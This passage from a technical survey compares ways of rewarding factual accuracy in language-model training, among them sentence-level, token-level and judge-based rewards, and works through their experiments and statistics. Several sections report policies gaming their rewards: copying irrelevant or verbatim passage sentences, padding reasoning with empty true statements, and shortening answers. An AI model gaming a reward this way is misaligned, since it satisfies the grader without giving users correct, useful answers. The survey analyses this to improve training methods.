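|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of first sentence | +0.3 | −0.5 | none | −0.2 |
| Last of second sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

PPO then passes this credit back to earlier tokens. A token's advantage is a weighted sum of the differences between results from that token onward and the value model's estimates. Each difference is multiplied by 0.95 for every token of distance, so one that occurs 20 tokens later counts about a third as much as an immediate one. A sentence's reward therefore affects that sentence most.

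The total is +0.9, even though the answer is wrong, because every acceptable sentence adds to it. Suppose the factuality model passes an extra sentence with probability q. Leaving aside completeness and the KL penalty, a relevant sentence without commas adds 0.3 + 0.5(2q − 1) on average, which is positive when q is above 20 per cent. An irrelevant one adds −0.3 + 0.5(2q − 1), which is positive when q is above 80 per cent. A sentence copied from the passages should easily exceed that threshold, so copying irrelevant sentences can raise the total. If the irrelevant sentence has a comma, it loses another 0.3, which makes its average contribution negative for any q.

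### Comparison with a preference reward

For comparison, the same annotators judged pairs of answers to the same questions, and the team trained a preference reward model on nearly 15,000 of these pairs. The team then trained a second policy against that model with PPO.

| Score on 948 test questions | Starting policy | Preference reward | Marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-sentences predicted relevant | 0.513 | 0.482 | 0.513 |
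| Sentences predicted free of factual errors | 0.749 | 0.781 | 0.816 |
| Completeness score | −0.053 | 0.101 | 0.139 |

These scores come from the reward models used to train the third policy, so they are biased in its favour. Human checks on 200 test questions are better evidence. Annotators found fewer factual errors in the third policy's answers than in those of the preference-trained policy. They judged its answer more complete in 19.5 per cent of cases and less complete in 9.5 per cent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

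On overall quality, they preferred the policy trained on marked errors in 30.5 per cent of cases (61) and the other policy in 24.5 per cent (49), with 45 per cent ties. The difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that training on marked errors did little or no harm to overall preference, even though only the other policy had trained on judgements of overall quality.

The preference reward model was also less accurate than the completeness model, predicting the annotators' choice in 57.2 per cent of pairs (guessing would score 50) against 70.9 per cent. Annotators may be inconsistent when they choose between two flawed answers, because they have to weigh different kinds of error, for example a false date in one against an omission in the other. But the two models were tested on different pairs, and a program had built the completeness pairs from annotators' corrections,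 which probably made them more regular.

The factuality model classified 77.8 per cent of sentences correctly. That is only about 10 percentage points better than a model that always predicted "no error" would do on similar data, since about 68 per cent of the labelled training sentences contained no factual error.

The question-answering experiment changed both the kind of feedback and its placement, but a second experiment, on toxic language, comes closer to isolating placement. It used GPT-2 and an existing toxicity scorer. One policy received a single score at the end of its text, and the other received a score after each sentence for how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. The sentence scores add up to the final score plus a constant, so both policies had essentially the same total reward. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single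 score and to 0.081 with sentence scores. The team tuned the two runs' settings separately, which may account for some of the difference.

### Removing one reward at a time

The three rewards conflict, as Wu and colleagues showed by removing each in turn. The table gives results on the 500 development questions.

| Training reward | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
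| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without facts | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. When asked how much it cost to raise the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, it described the accident and the salvage, then gave the total cost of the disaster twice.

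When the policy was trained without the factual reward, its answers became short, direct and often false. In one example, it said that raising a ship had cost about $2 billion, but the passages gave that figure for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. The policy's factual score was 0.640, well below the starting policy's 0.735, so the relevance and completeness rewards together had made it less faithful to the passages.

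Small changes to the weights had similar but milder effects. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter and cut the factual score from 0.860 to 0.760. In the calculation above, this change raises the threshold from 70 to 90 per cent for an irrelevant sentence to increase the reward.

These results may not carry over to other settings. T5-large is tiny by current standards, the question-answering results come from a single dataset, and the policy could copy from passages known to contain the answer. The reward models were also trained only on T5's output and might not generalise to another model's writing, so the team did not use them to score ChatGPT's answers.

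### Scoring the sentences of a model's reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Rewarding only the final answer reinforces false statements in the reasoning whenever the answer is correct. Li and Ng (2025) therefore score each sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia extracts supplied for training in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. A small classifier gives +1 if the evidence implies the sentence, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither, as with "Wait" or "Let me check". The total reward is the average sentence score plus 1 if the final answer is correct or 0 if it is wrong.

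GRPO turns the totals into one advantage per answer. The method, called FSPO, then adjusts the sign of that advantage for each sentence. Tokens always get a positive advantage in supported sentences and a negative one in contradicted sentences, while those in neutral sentences keep the sign of the answer's advantage. For example, if a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, a supported sentence in it gets +1 and the other sentences keep −1.

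A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2 to 58.4 per cent after the model was trained on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematical problems. The gain is measured against the untrained model, so it includes any improvement that a final-answer reward alone would have produced. Li and Ng compare the sentence-level and final-answer rewards directly only in training curves for one mathematics test and one test of spotting hallucinated answers. FSPO ended higher on both. It also did better than GRPO with the sentence scores averaged into the reward, which suggests that assigning credit to individual sentences helped.

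Under such a reward, any sentence that restates the evidence scores +1, even if it does nothing to answer the question. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* that policies exploited step rewards this way, filling their reasoning with correct sentences that added no information. The paper's method deducts points when several sentences repeat the same earlier one, and gives every token of the reasoning −1 if the final answer is wrong.

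The policy also gets a second attempt. When the classifier finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts the reasoning just before it and has the policy continue from there. If the original attempt earns −1 and the new one +1, the shared opening gets an average of 0, so training mainly discourages the old continuation and encourages the new one.

The small models studied often gave faithful answers after reasoning that contained unfaithful statements. On questions about news articles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave faithful answers 67 per cent of the time, but only 6 per cent of its reasoning texts were faithful throughout. Training with GRPO and a final-answer reward made the answers more faithful but the reasoning less so.

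The table shows averages for this model over five reading tests. Accuracy here measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Training | Faithful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO, final answer only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| Sentence rewards and second attempts | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Sentence rewards without second attempts | 67.2% | 54.3 |

Without the second attempts, sentence rewards barely changed faithfulness, which ended ten points lower than with the final-answer reward. The accuracy gain over GRPO is probably inflated, because the GRPO run made the model less accurate, which rewarding correct answers should not do. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, GRPO did not reduce accuracy, and the full method's lead was smaller, at 73.7 against 69.9.

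A separate method, *FaithRL* (2026), also rewards reasoning steps that the evidence supports. It increased the share of such steps during training and outperformed GRPO on two mathematics tests outside its training data.

### How far to trust the checker

A sentence can contain both true and false facts, and a checker can be wrong about either. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into individual facts and records which tokens express each one. A checker then gives each fact a score r between −1 and +1. To estimate how reliable the score is, the program removes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and runs the checker again. If the score barely changes, it probably did not depend on the evidence.

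The size of the change, Δ, sets a weight w, and the weight determines how much the fact's own score replaces the answer's advantage A:

w = σ((Δ − 0.16) / 0.2)

fact's advantage = (1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

Suppose an answer has an advantage of +1 and contains a fact scored −0.8. If removing the key sentence changes the score by 0.9, then w is 0.98 and the fact's tokens get −0.76. If the score changes by only 0.05, w is 0.37 and the tokens get +0.34, so training still reinforces them.

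This protects true statements from the checker's mistakes, but it also protects invented claims that the evidence doesn't address. No source mentions a car park at Hale, so removing a sentence would change little. Even with a score of −1 and no change at all, w is 0.31, and the claim about the car park would get an advantage of +0.38 in an otherwise good answer.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 17.9 on four hallucination tests before training, 23.2 after GRPO with rewards for the final answer and format, and 25.4 with the full method. Most of the improvement therefore came without checking facts. Spreading the facts' advantages over whole sentences reduced the average to 24.4, as did trusting every verdict fully. The differences are small, but the full method beat GRPO on all four tests with both models tried.

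The method also raised the score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 53 to 63 per cent. This is hard to explain, since the mathematical problems in the training data had received ordinary GRPO rewards. The runs may have differed in some other way.

### Penalising only the wrong words

In the methods for reasoning, the strength of a factual correction still depends on the advantage of the whole answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove that dependence in *BALTO*, which they apply to answers written from supplied documents. They found that in a financial dataset only 2.8 per cent of an answer's tokens were wrong on average, yet almost every group of eight answers included at least one with an error. A penalty on the whole answer would therefore fall mostly on correct text.

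The checker finds the smallest wrong part of each false claim, such as a percentage, and gives each token in it −1. Tokens in supported claims split positive credit equal to the total penalty, so with 3 wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05. An answer with no errors gets no credit, so adding safe facts to it earns nothing.

The team varied this scheme with an 8-billion-parameter model on the financial questions. Informativeness measures how well an answer preserves the information in the untrained model's answer.

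| Credit | Answers without errors | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, wrong words only | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| Penalties only | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| Fixed +1 for each supported token | 49.6% | 77.4% |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% |
| Checker misses 20% of wrong tokens | 87.5% | 55.7% |
| Checker marks 20% of supported tokens wrong | 76.5% | 43.4% |

Penalties alone made answers less informative and less faithful than balanced credit did. A fixed bonus for supported text preserved more information but left errors in half the answers. False alarms did much more harm than missed errors. However, there are far more supported tokens than wrong ones, so mislabelling 20 per cent of the supported tokens introduces many more mistakes than mislabelling the same share of wrong ones. False alarms are also common in practice. In a human check of 90 answers, about 19 per cent of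 the claims the checker had flagged were not errors.

The closest comparison is GRPO that uses the same checker but rewards the whole answer for its share of correct claims. On the financial questions, 91.7 per cent of its answers were error-free and informativeness was 51.1 per cent, so the main benefit of marking individual words was to preserve information. On RAGTruth, a varied set of document-based tasks, it raised error-free answers from 92.0 to 98.4 per cent and slightly lowered informativeness.

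Even the balanced method lost a lot of information. Li and colleagues multiply the two measures to get an overall score. An untrained model keeps 100 per cent of its own information by definition. On the financial questions, training lowered the overall score of their 4-billion-parameter model from 57.1 to 37.3.

### Counting words that occur together

In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid the work of checking every sentence by replacing the checker with co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia. A small model extracts a subject and an object from each sentence, and an index counts how often their words occur near each other. A sentence gets −0.2 if they never do, −0.1 for one to four occurrences, 0 for five to 19, and +0.1 for 20 or more.

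The team checked 700 sentences by hand. Of those with a count of zero, 24 per cent were correct, compared with 81 per cent of those with a count of at least 20. The count does not depend on what the sentence claims about the two things. "Einstein was born in Princeton" would probably earn the top reward because the two names often appear together, while an obscure fact would be penalised.

Each token's reward combines its sentence's score with rewards for the final answer and the format. Normalising these rewards within the group preserves the differences between sentences within an answer. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answering from memory, average accuracy over five tests was:

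| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| Final answer and format | 32.6% |
| Counts and format | 32.5% |
| All three, counts averaged over the answer | 35.5% |
| All three, counts for each sentence | 37.7% |

Averaging the counts over the whole answer preserved more than half of the five-point gain over the final-answer reward, and assigning them to individual sentences added the rest. Training took under two hours on average across two Qwen3 models, compared with ten for FSPO.

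The final answers improved more than the reasoning did. On 1,000 questions that require combining facts, the share of supported claims in the Llama model's reasoning rose only from 83.7 to 85.0 per cent after training. The reward treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. The accuracy figures do not show whether the model also gave more wrong answers.

### FSPO in other teams' experiments

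Several of these teams also ran FSPO, which gives a better idea of whether sentence scores reliably improve on a final-answer reward.

| Team | Model | Measure | GRPO, final answer | FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Faithful answers | 77.3% | 69.5% |
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B | Faithful answers | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | Faithful answers | 81.8% | 90.2% |
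| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | Average of four hallucination tests | 23.2 | 20.0 |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Average of four hallucination tests | 18.0 | 16.2 |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Average accuracy on five tests | 32.6% | 33.5% |

FSPO did better in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three. Each team tested FSPO as a rival to its own method and may have tuned it less carefully. The models were also all smaller than the ones Li and Ng used. Still, the results do not support a general claim that scoring each sentence works better than scoring the final answer.

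Xie and colleagues attribute the poor results to sentences that mix true and false facts, because every token in such a sentence receives the same signal. The experiments with second attempts and with penalties alone point to another possible cause. A penalty makes a false statement less likely, but the model may replace it with another false statement unless training also reinforces a true alternative.

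## A judge that compares each sentence with its sources and then with the facts

Most of the sentence-level rewards above test a sentence against supplied text, so a policy that copies a mistake from the text gets full credit for it. In September 2025, Ma and colleagues proposed a judge that gives each sentence two labels, one for agreement with the supplied documents and one for truth. They call it the Thinking-supervised Reward Model (TRM). (*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses the same abbreviation for an unrelated model that scores reasoning traces.)

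Their example is George Orwell's novel *1984*, which he wrote in 1948 and published in 1949. If someone asks when Orwell wrote it and the supplied document gives 1949, answering 1949 is faithful to the document but incorrect.

Small models often make this kind of mistake. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave three of them passages with a planted error. Of their 2,350 answers, 59.6 per cent repeated the error, 36.2 per cent were wrong in some other way, and only 4.3 per cent were correct answers from memory. Given the correct passage, the same models answered 53 to 73 per cent of these questions correctly.

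*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that a change of answer should be judged by the evidence available at the time, because credible evidence can point to a wrong answer. A reward for truth penalises the policy even when it trusted a credible document, and this can cause problems in training. If every sampled answer gives the wrong date, 1949, they all lose the same amount and GRPO learns nothing from the mistake. If one answer leaves the date out, GRPO reinforces the omission, and the policy may start omitting dates that its documents give correctly. A reward for truth can still teach the policy something useful when a bad document shows signs of error, such as an old date or an implausible figure.

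### Four combinations of labels

Ma and colleagues collected 2,133 questions from Tencent's commercial search engine in China, with about four answers to each. A program split the answers into 93,322 sentences, or roughly 11 per answer, treating each heading and list item as a unit.

Annotation took two rounds. In the first, annotators marked whether each sentence agreed with the supporting documents. In the second, a different annotator saw the question, the documents, the answer and the first label, and decided whether the sentence was true. This annotator could search the web and consult reference works and specialist databases. They also wrote a short explanation of the verdict, which started from the first label. About 13 per cent of the sentences were incorrect.

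The paper gives an example of each combination:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Vodka can reach 96 per cent alcohol, as the document says. | A seller who fails to deliver owes three to ten times the price. The document says so, but the law it cites sets no such ratio. |
| **Unfaithful** | 100 grams of ham sausage contain about 212 kcal. No document says so, but the figure is reasonable. | Sketching a cube teaches students to combine square and round forms. |

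A reward based only on the documents would get both the legal claim and the sausage wrong, in opposite directions.

The second annotator saw the first label, and may have looked less hard for errors after reading "faithful". Errors copied from a document are the most important ones to capture in this data. Another annotator who had not seen the label would have provided a check on this possible bias.

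The instructions for the judge are also fairly lenient. The judge should count sentences without substance as faithful, and mark a sentence incorrect only if it cannot reasonably infer the sentence from the context or common sense. It could well accept the invented free car park at Hale as a reasonable inference.

### From labels to a judge

The judge started as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. In the supervised stage, it learned to imitate the annotations. For each sentence, it writes the faithfulness label, then a reason, then the correctness label. Because a language model's next token depends on what it has already written, the faithfulness label and the reason can both influence the correctness label. The supervised stage took about four hours on 128 graphics processors.

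The team then trained the judge further with GRPO. The basic reward for each sentence was

reward = c + 0.5 f

where c rewards the right correctness label and f the right faithfulness label. Suppose each is 1 for a match with the annotators and 0 otherwise. A judge that calls the 1949 sentence faithful and correct then earns 0.5, and one that calls it faithful and incorrect earns 1.5. Chen, Zhao and colleagues later rewarded both final and intermediate verdicts in a similar way, but checked the intermediate ones with another model instead of human labels.

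Training on c alone made the judge worse than the supervised version, both at finding incorrect sentences and at finding the worst answer to a question. Adding the faithfulness term helped only with finding the worst answer. The judge improved on both measures only when the team added a bonus for catching an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one.

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the reasoning from faithfulness to correctness is usually short, so exploration has few alternatives to discover and turns up bad reasoning that happens to end in the right label. The other is that correct sentences are so common that the judge overfits to them.

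A short calculation supports the second explanation. Let p be the probability that a sentence is incorrect, given what the judge can tell. If a right label earns 1 and a wrong one 0, flagging the sentence pays only when p is above 50 per cent. Few sentences look that bad when 87 per cent are correct. With a bonus and a penalty of size b, flagging pays when

p(1 + b) > (1 − p) − pb, that is, when p > 1/(2 + 2b)

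At b = 1 the threshold falls to 25 per cent. The team measured the judge by its F1 score on incorrect sentences, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sentences that are incorrect) and recall (the share of incorrect sentences that the judge flags). For well-calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 attainable, or about 17 per cent with scores around 0.34. Training on plain accuracy therefore pushes the judge to flag too few sentences, and the sentence-level F1 fell steadily during both runs without the bonus. The bonus reversed this fall without increasing the room for exploration, so limited room for exploration cannot explain the reversal.

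### How many errors it catches

The team compared TRM with an outcome-supervised and a process-supervised reward model built from the same starting model. The test set had 214 questions, 864 answers and 9,254 sentences, of which 12.1 per cent were incorrect. The last column shows how often each judge identified the worst answer to a question.

| Judge | F1 on incorrect sentences | Found the worst answer |
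|---|---|---|
| Flag every sentence | 0.217 | n/a |
| Outcome-supervised | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Process-supervised | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| TRM without written reasons | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| TRM | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| TRM with reinforcement | 0.345 | 36.9% |

Flagging every sentence catches all the errors with a precision of 12.1 per cent, so its F1 is 2 × 0.121 / 1.121 = 0.217. An F1 of 0.345 looks modest compared with that baseline. The outcome-supervised model is at a disadvantage on this measure because it produces one score per answer, which the test assigns to every sentence.

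Ma and colleagues also report F1 on correct sentences, and precision and recall can be calculated from the two scores. TRM with reinforcement catches about 30 per cent of the incorrect sentences, and about 41 per cent of the sentences it flags are incorrect. That means it finds about 330 of 1,120 errors and wrongly flags about 470 correct sentences. The process-supervised model catches about 26 per cent of the errors, with a precision of 43 per cent. TRM finds about 45 more errors than that model but wrongly flags nearly 90 more correct sentences.

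A judge that passed every sentence would be right 87.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than TRM (86.3 per cent). It would be useless as a reward, so the F1 score on errors is a better measure here than accuracy.

Most of TRM's advantage seems to come from the written reasons. Labelling faithfulness first, without reasons, raised F1 by only 0.004 over the process-supervised model. That gain is smaller than the margin of error on each F1 score, which is about 0.027 either way if sentences are independent, yet the paper treats it as direct evidence for the faithfulness step. Written reasons added another 0.015, and reinforcement learning added 0.006. The reinforcement learning took about 24 hours on 128 processors, after which the model caught roughly ten more errors and raised a dozen more false alarms.

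Even the whole gain of 0.025 over the process-supervised model is uncertain. All the judges labelled the same sentences, which makes the differences between their scores more precise than the margins for single scores suggest, but errors in the same answer often occur together, which makes the differences less precise. The gain of two percentage points in finding the worst answer is at most five questions. The team also chose the version of each judge that detected bad answers best. If it used the test questions to choose, the detection rates are too high.

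The annotators could look things up, but TRM is given only the question, the documents and the answer, and otherwise relies on what it learned in training. It may have learned when Orwell wrote *1984*, but for the Elmford ferry it would have only the old timetable. *OpenReward* (2025) addresses this limitation with a reward model that can search for outside evidence while it evaluates a long answer.

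A different approach keeps the two questions separate and works with probabilities. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write the chance that a claim is true as

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true if unfaithful)

and estimate each part on its own. For claims in long answers that the documents do not support, they remove the documents and measure how probable the model finds the same words without them. If a claim is 80 per cent likely to be faithful, and such claims are true 90 per cent of the time when faithful and 40 per cent when not, its chance of being true is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. The formula makes it explicit that faithfulness is evidence of truth, and that its value depends on how reliable the documents are. It requires no written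 reasons, though it does need labelled claims for calibration.

### Adding a preference model

Because a short answer can be correct but contain too little to be useful, Ma and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on two rewards at once. TRM scored each sentence for correctness. A preference model compared the whole answer with a fixed "anchor" answer to the same question, and every sentence received the result:

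sentence reward = TRM score + w × preference

The preference is positive if the new answer beats the anchor and negative if it loses. The team gave the two rewards weights in a ratio of 1 to 2, so w = 2. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1:

| | Answer beats the anchor | Answer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sentence | 3 | −1 |
| Incorrect sentence | 2 | −2 |

With these numbers, a false sentence in a winning answer earns more than a true sentence in a losing one. A sentence's own score shifts its reward by one point, while winning or losing shifts the reward for every sentence in the answer by four. Whether this reward favours correct answers depends heavily on whether the preference model prefers them.

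The team chose as the anchor an answer in which TRM had found no errors. This is meant to stop the policy from learning to beat a bad answer, but a perfect score from TRM is weak evidence that an answer is correct. If TRM's verdicts are independent and as accurate as on the test set, a fully correct answer of 11 sentences gets a perfect score only about 52 per cent of the time, because of false alarms, and an answer of the same length with one error gets one about 39 per cent of the time. If the run with the preference reward alone used the same anchors, it also benefited from any help TRM gave in choosing them.

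The team trained one set of policies on 9,423 new search questions from Tencent and tested them on 94 questions chosen to be hard, each with at least one known incorrect answer. It trained another set on 8,618 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese dataset that supplies documents and reference answers, and tested them on 100 randomly chosen questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded all the answers. To grade usefulness, it compared each answer with one from the untrained policy, in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

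| Test set and reward | Fully correct answers | Average share of correct sentences | Wins / ties / losses on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tencent (94)** | | | |
| None | 48 | 88.8% | n/a |
| Preference only | 53 | 86.7% | 34 / 32 / 28 |
| TRM only | 50 | 88.8% | 33 / 34 / 27 |
| Both | 59 | 91.6% | 43 / 31 / 20 |
| **CRUD (100)** | | | |
| None | 66 | 90.8% | n/a |
| Preference only | 76 | 91.8% | 76 / 18 / 6 |
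| TRM only | 84 | 89.5% | 79 / 14 / 7 |
| Both | 86 | 94.9% | 85 / 12 / 3 |

Combining the rewards gave the best result on every measure in both test sets. Each reward alone gave less consistent results. On the Tencent questions, the preference reward alone produced more answers with no errors but lowered the average share of correct sentences, so the flawed answers must have become worse.

TRM alone had an even stronger effect of this kind on CRUD. It reduced the number of flawed answers from 34 to 16, but the average share of correct sentences across all answers also fell. The flawed answers must therefore have had only about 34 per cent of their sentences correct, compared with 73 per cent before training. Short answers would explain this, because a wrong answer of one sentence scores zero. They would also fit the concern that led the team to add a preference model, although GPT-4.1 still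 preferred the policy trained on TRM alone to the untrained one by 79 to 7.

### How large the gains are

The paper's headline gain in correctness, 30.3 per cent, is the relative increase from 66 to 86 fully correct answers on CRUD, a rise of 20 percentage points. On the Tencent questions, fully correct answers rose from 48 to 59, a relative gain of 23 per cent.

The headline 35 per cent gain in usefulness is harder to derive from the results. On Tencent, using both rewards produced 43 wins, compared with 34 for the preference reward alone and 33 for TRM alone, which are relative gains of 26 and 30 per cent. On CRUD, the corresponding gains are 12 and 8 per cent. The 35 per cent figure may come from the difference between the 85 per cent win rate on CRUD and 50 per cent, but that difference would be in percentage points and would count ties as losses.

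Each test has about a hundred questions, so chance could account for much of this. The table gives rough 95 per cent intervals for the gain in fully correct answers, calculated as if the two sets of answers were independent samples.

| Comparison | Gain, percentage points | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards against none, Tencent | 11.7 | −2 to 26 |
| Both rewards against none, CRUD | 20.0 | 8 to 32 |
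| Both rewards against preference only, Tencent | 6.4 | −8 to 20 |
| Both rewards against preference only, CRUD | 10.0 | −1 to 21 |

The gain over the untrained policy could be due to chance on Tencent but probably isn't on CRUD. Comparing TRM with the preference reward alone matters more, because a developer would probably already have a preference model. The intervals for that comparison include zero on both test sets, and also when the two sets are pooled (a gain of 8 points, give or take 9). The policies answered the same questions, so comparing each question's results before and after training could well give narrower intervals.

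For usefulness on Tencent, 43 wins against 20 losses is unlikely to be luck, but the results for each reward alone, 34 to 28 and 33 to 27, easily could be. On CRUD, every trained policy beat the untrained one by a huge margin, so much of the gain may come from something any of these rewards could teach, such as a style of answer that suits CRUD's questions.

These intervals also leave out variation between training runs. If Ma and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, they would get a somewhat different policy. *Why2Speak* (2026), which compared rewards for accuracy and for faithful reasoning, ran its accuracy objective with three seeds and found more variation between those runs than between the two objectives. It therefore recommends treating the training run as the unit of comparison, which would make each row in the policy table a single observation.

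Using GPT-4.1 as the only grader is also a problem, because language models are often wrong when they call a claim false, and the instructions for grading correctness require it to mark even suspected errors. When Fadeeva's team had GPT-4o label claims with the help of web search, its "true" labels were right about 90 per cent of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40 per cent of the time. Human review of the doubtful cases raised overall accuracy on one part of the data from 78 to 91 per cent.

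False alarms of this kind count against long answers, just as real errors do, so a policy could score better on this measure by writing less. For the Tencent questions, the team reduced the risk by showing GPT-4.1 several incorrect answers to each question with the mistakes marked. That should help GPT-4.1 recognise those mistakes, but a policy can also make new ones.

GPT-4.1 judged usefulness from the question and the two answers, without the documents. It had to rely on its own knowledge to notice an error, so it could prefer a false answer that looked complete. Its instructions define the best answer as one that answers every part of the question with nothing redundant. The paper seems to use these instructions for the preference model too. If so, training and testing rewarded the same definition of usefulness, and no person checked whether readers agreed with it.

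### The comparison that is missing

The experiment by Ma and colleagues gives some reason to think that adding a correctness judge to a preference model helps. But they did not train a policy on the outcome-supervised or the process-supervised model, so the experiment does not test whether the judge needs to label faithfulness first or write out its reasons. TRM's lead on fixed answers is not enough to show that these steps are needed in training, because such leads predicted training results poorly in the work of Shang and colleagues. A direct test would train more policies with the same preference model, replacing TRM with each of the simpler judges and using several seeds for each.

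*GRACE* (2026) comes closer to such a test for the reasoning that precedes an answer. It trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO, first with a reward for the final result alone and then with an added reward for the faithfulness of each step. With the result-only reward, the smallest, 1.7-billion-parameter model got better at the task, but its reasoning became less faithful. Its faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6 with one judge and from 68.2 to 64.8 with another. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, adding the step reward improved both task results and faithfulness over the result-only reward. This comparison isolates the effect of adding a faithfulness reward, but it does not show what a further check against the facts would add.

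### Sentences that the policy writes itself

Source support can also be a poor reward when the source is right, because a policy can earn it by copying. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, analysed a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. If s is the support rate for sentences the policy writes itself, s′ the rate for copied ones, and ρ the share of copied sentences, then

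reward = s + ρ(s′ − s)

According to human labels on answers from the RAGTruth dataset, 12.2 per cent of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9 per cent of the sentences they copied. At those rates, a policy that switched from writing every sentence itself to copying every sentence would raise its reward from 0.88 to 0.98 without getting better at writing from sources.

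The table shows the effect of training on Qwen3.5-9B, tested on the ASQA questions. The copy share is the percentage of words that are in sequences of at least five words copied verbatim from the passages. The last column shows how often the answer contained the expected short answers.

| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
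| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Every kind of training raised the reward and lowered the share of expected answers. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying but led to more refusals. A direct penalty on copying made the policy refuse to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions.

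Scoring each sentence separately did not solve the problem, because a copied sentence still passes the check. Pham and colleagues therefore give a sentence credit only if fewer than half of its words are in verbatim matches, the passages support it, and the question alone does not. The last condition excludes empty statements such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. GRPO then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers sampled for the question, so a copied sentence gets the lowest advantage in the group even if the rest of its answer is excellent.

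The team tested four models on five datasets. Among sentences the model wrote itself, the share that were unsupported fell by a median of 38 per cent, and the number that were supported rose by a median of 46 per cent. The plain sentence reward also made the models' own sentences more reliable, but it increased copying in every setting. The team trained all the methods with the same checker and measured the results with different models, so this comparison of rewards is better controlled than the TRM experiment. But each rival method had only one training run.

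Human annotators also checked Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 questions and found 24.8 per cent of sentences unsupported after training, compared with 33.2 per cent before. In 75 blind comparisons of whole answers, annotators preferred the trained model 22 times and the untrained one 12 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Two language-model judges rated the two models' answers about equal.

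This reward would still give full credit to "Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949" if a passage said so and the policy paraphrased it. TRM could catch that error, but it does not penalise copying, since a sentence copied from an accurate document is both faithful and correct. Adding TRM's truth label as a fourth condition could in principle combine the two methods. The benefit might be small with a judge that misses 70 per cent of errors and wrongly flags about 6 per cent of correct sentences.

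## Training on automatically checked facts

Many questions come without documents, so the policy must answer from memory and the checker must find its own evidence. Searches rarely settle every statement in a long answer, so the reward needs a rule for those left unsettled. Two teams presented opposite rules at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues split the answer into claims, count those that the evidence supports, and add rewards for detail and relevance. Chen, Asai and colleagues give the whole answer one point unless the evidence contradicts it.

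### A reward with three terms

The first team started from the weak factual accuracy of reasoning models. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, evidence supported 55.0 per cent of the claims made by DeepSeek-V3, but only 44.7 per cent of those made by its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. The team suspects that training on mathematics and code does too little to improve factual accuracy.

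It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 invented questions, such as why some materials conduct electricity better than others. For 3,000 of them, the model wrote ten answers to each, with reasoning, and learned to imitate the one with the highest factual precision. For the other 4,000, it wrote four answers at a time, and a version of GRPO reinforced the better ones. For an answer with F supported claims out of T, the reward adds F/(T + 1) for precision, λ log(1 + F) for detail, and μ if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's own. The judge is the starting model itself. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. For the final tests, the team used different grading models from those used in training, running the original VeriScore program and having GPT-4o compare answers.

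The table shows averages over the six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
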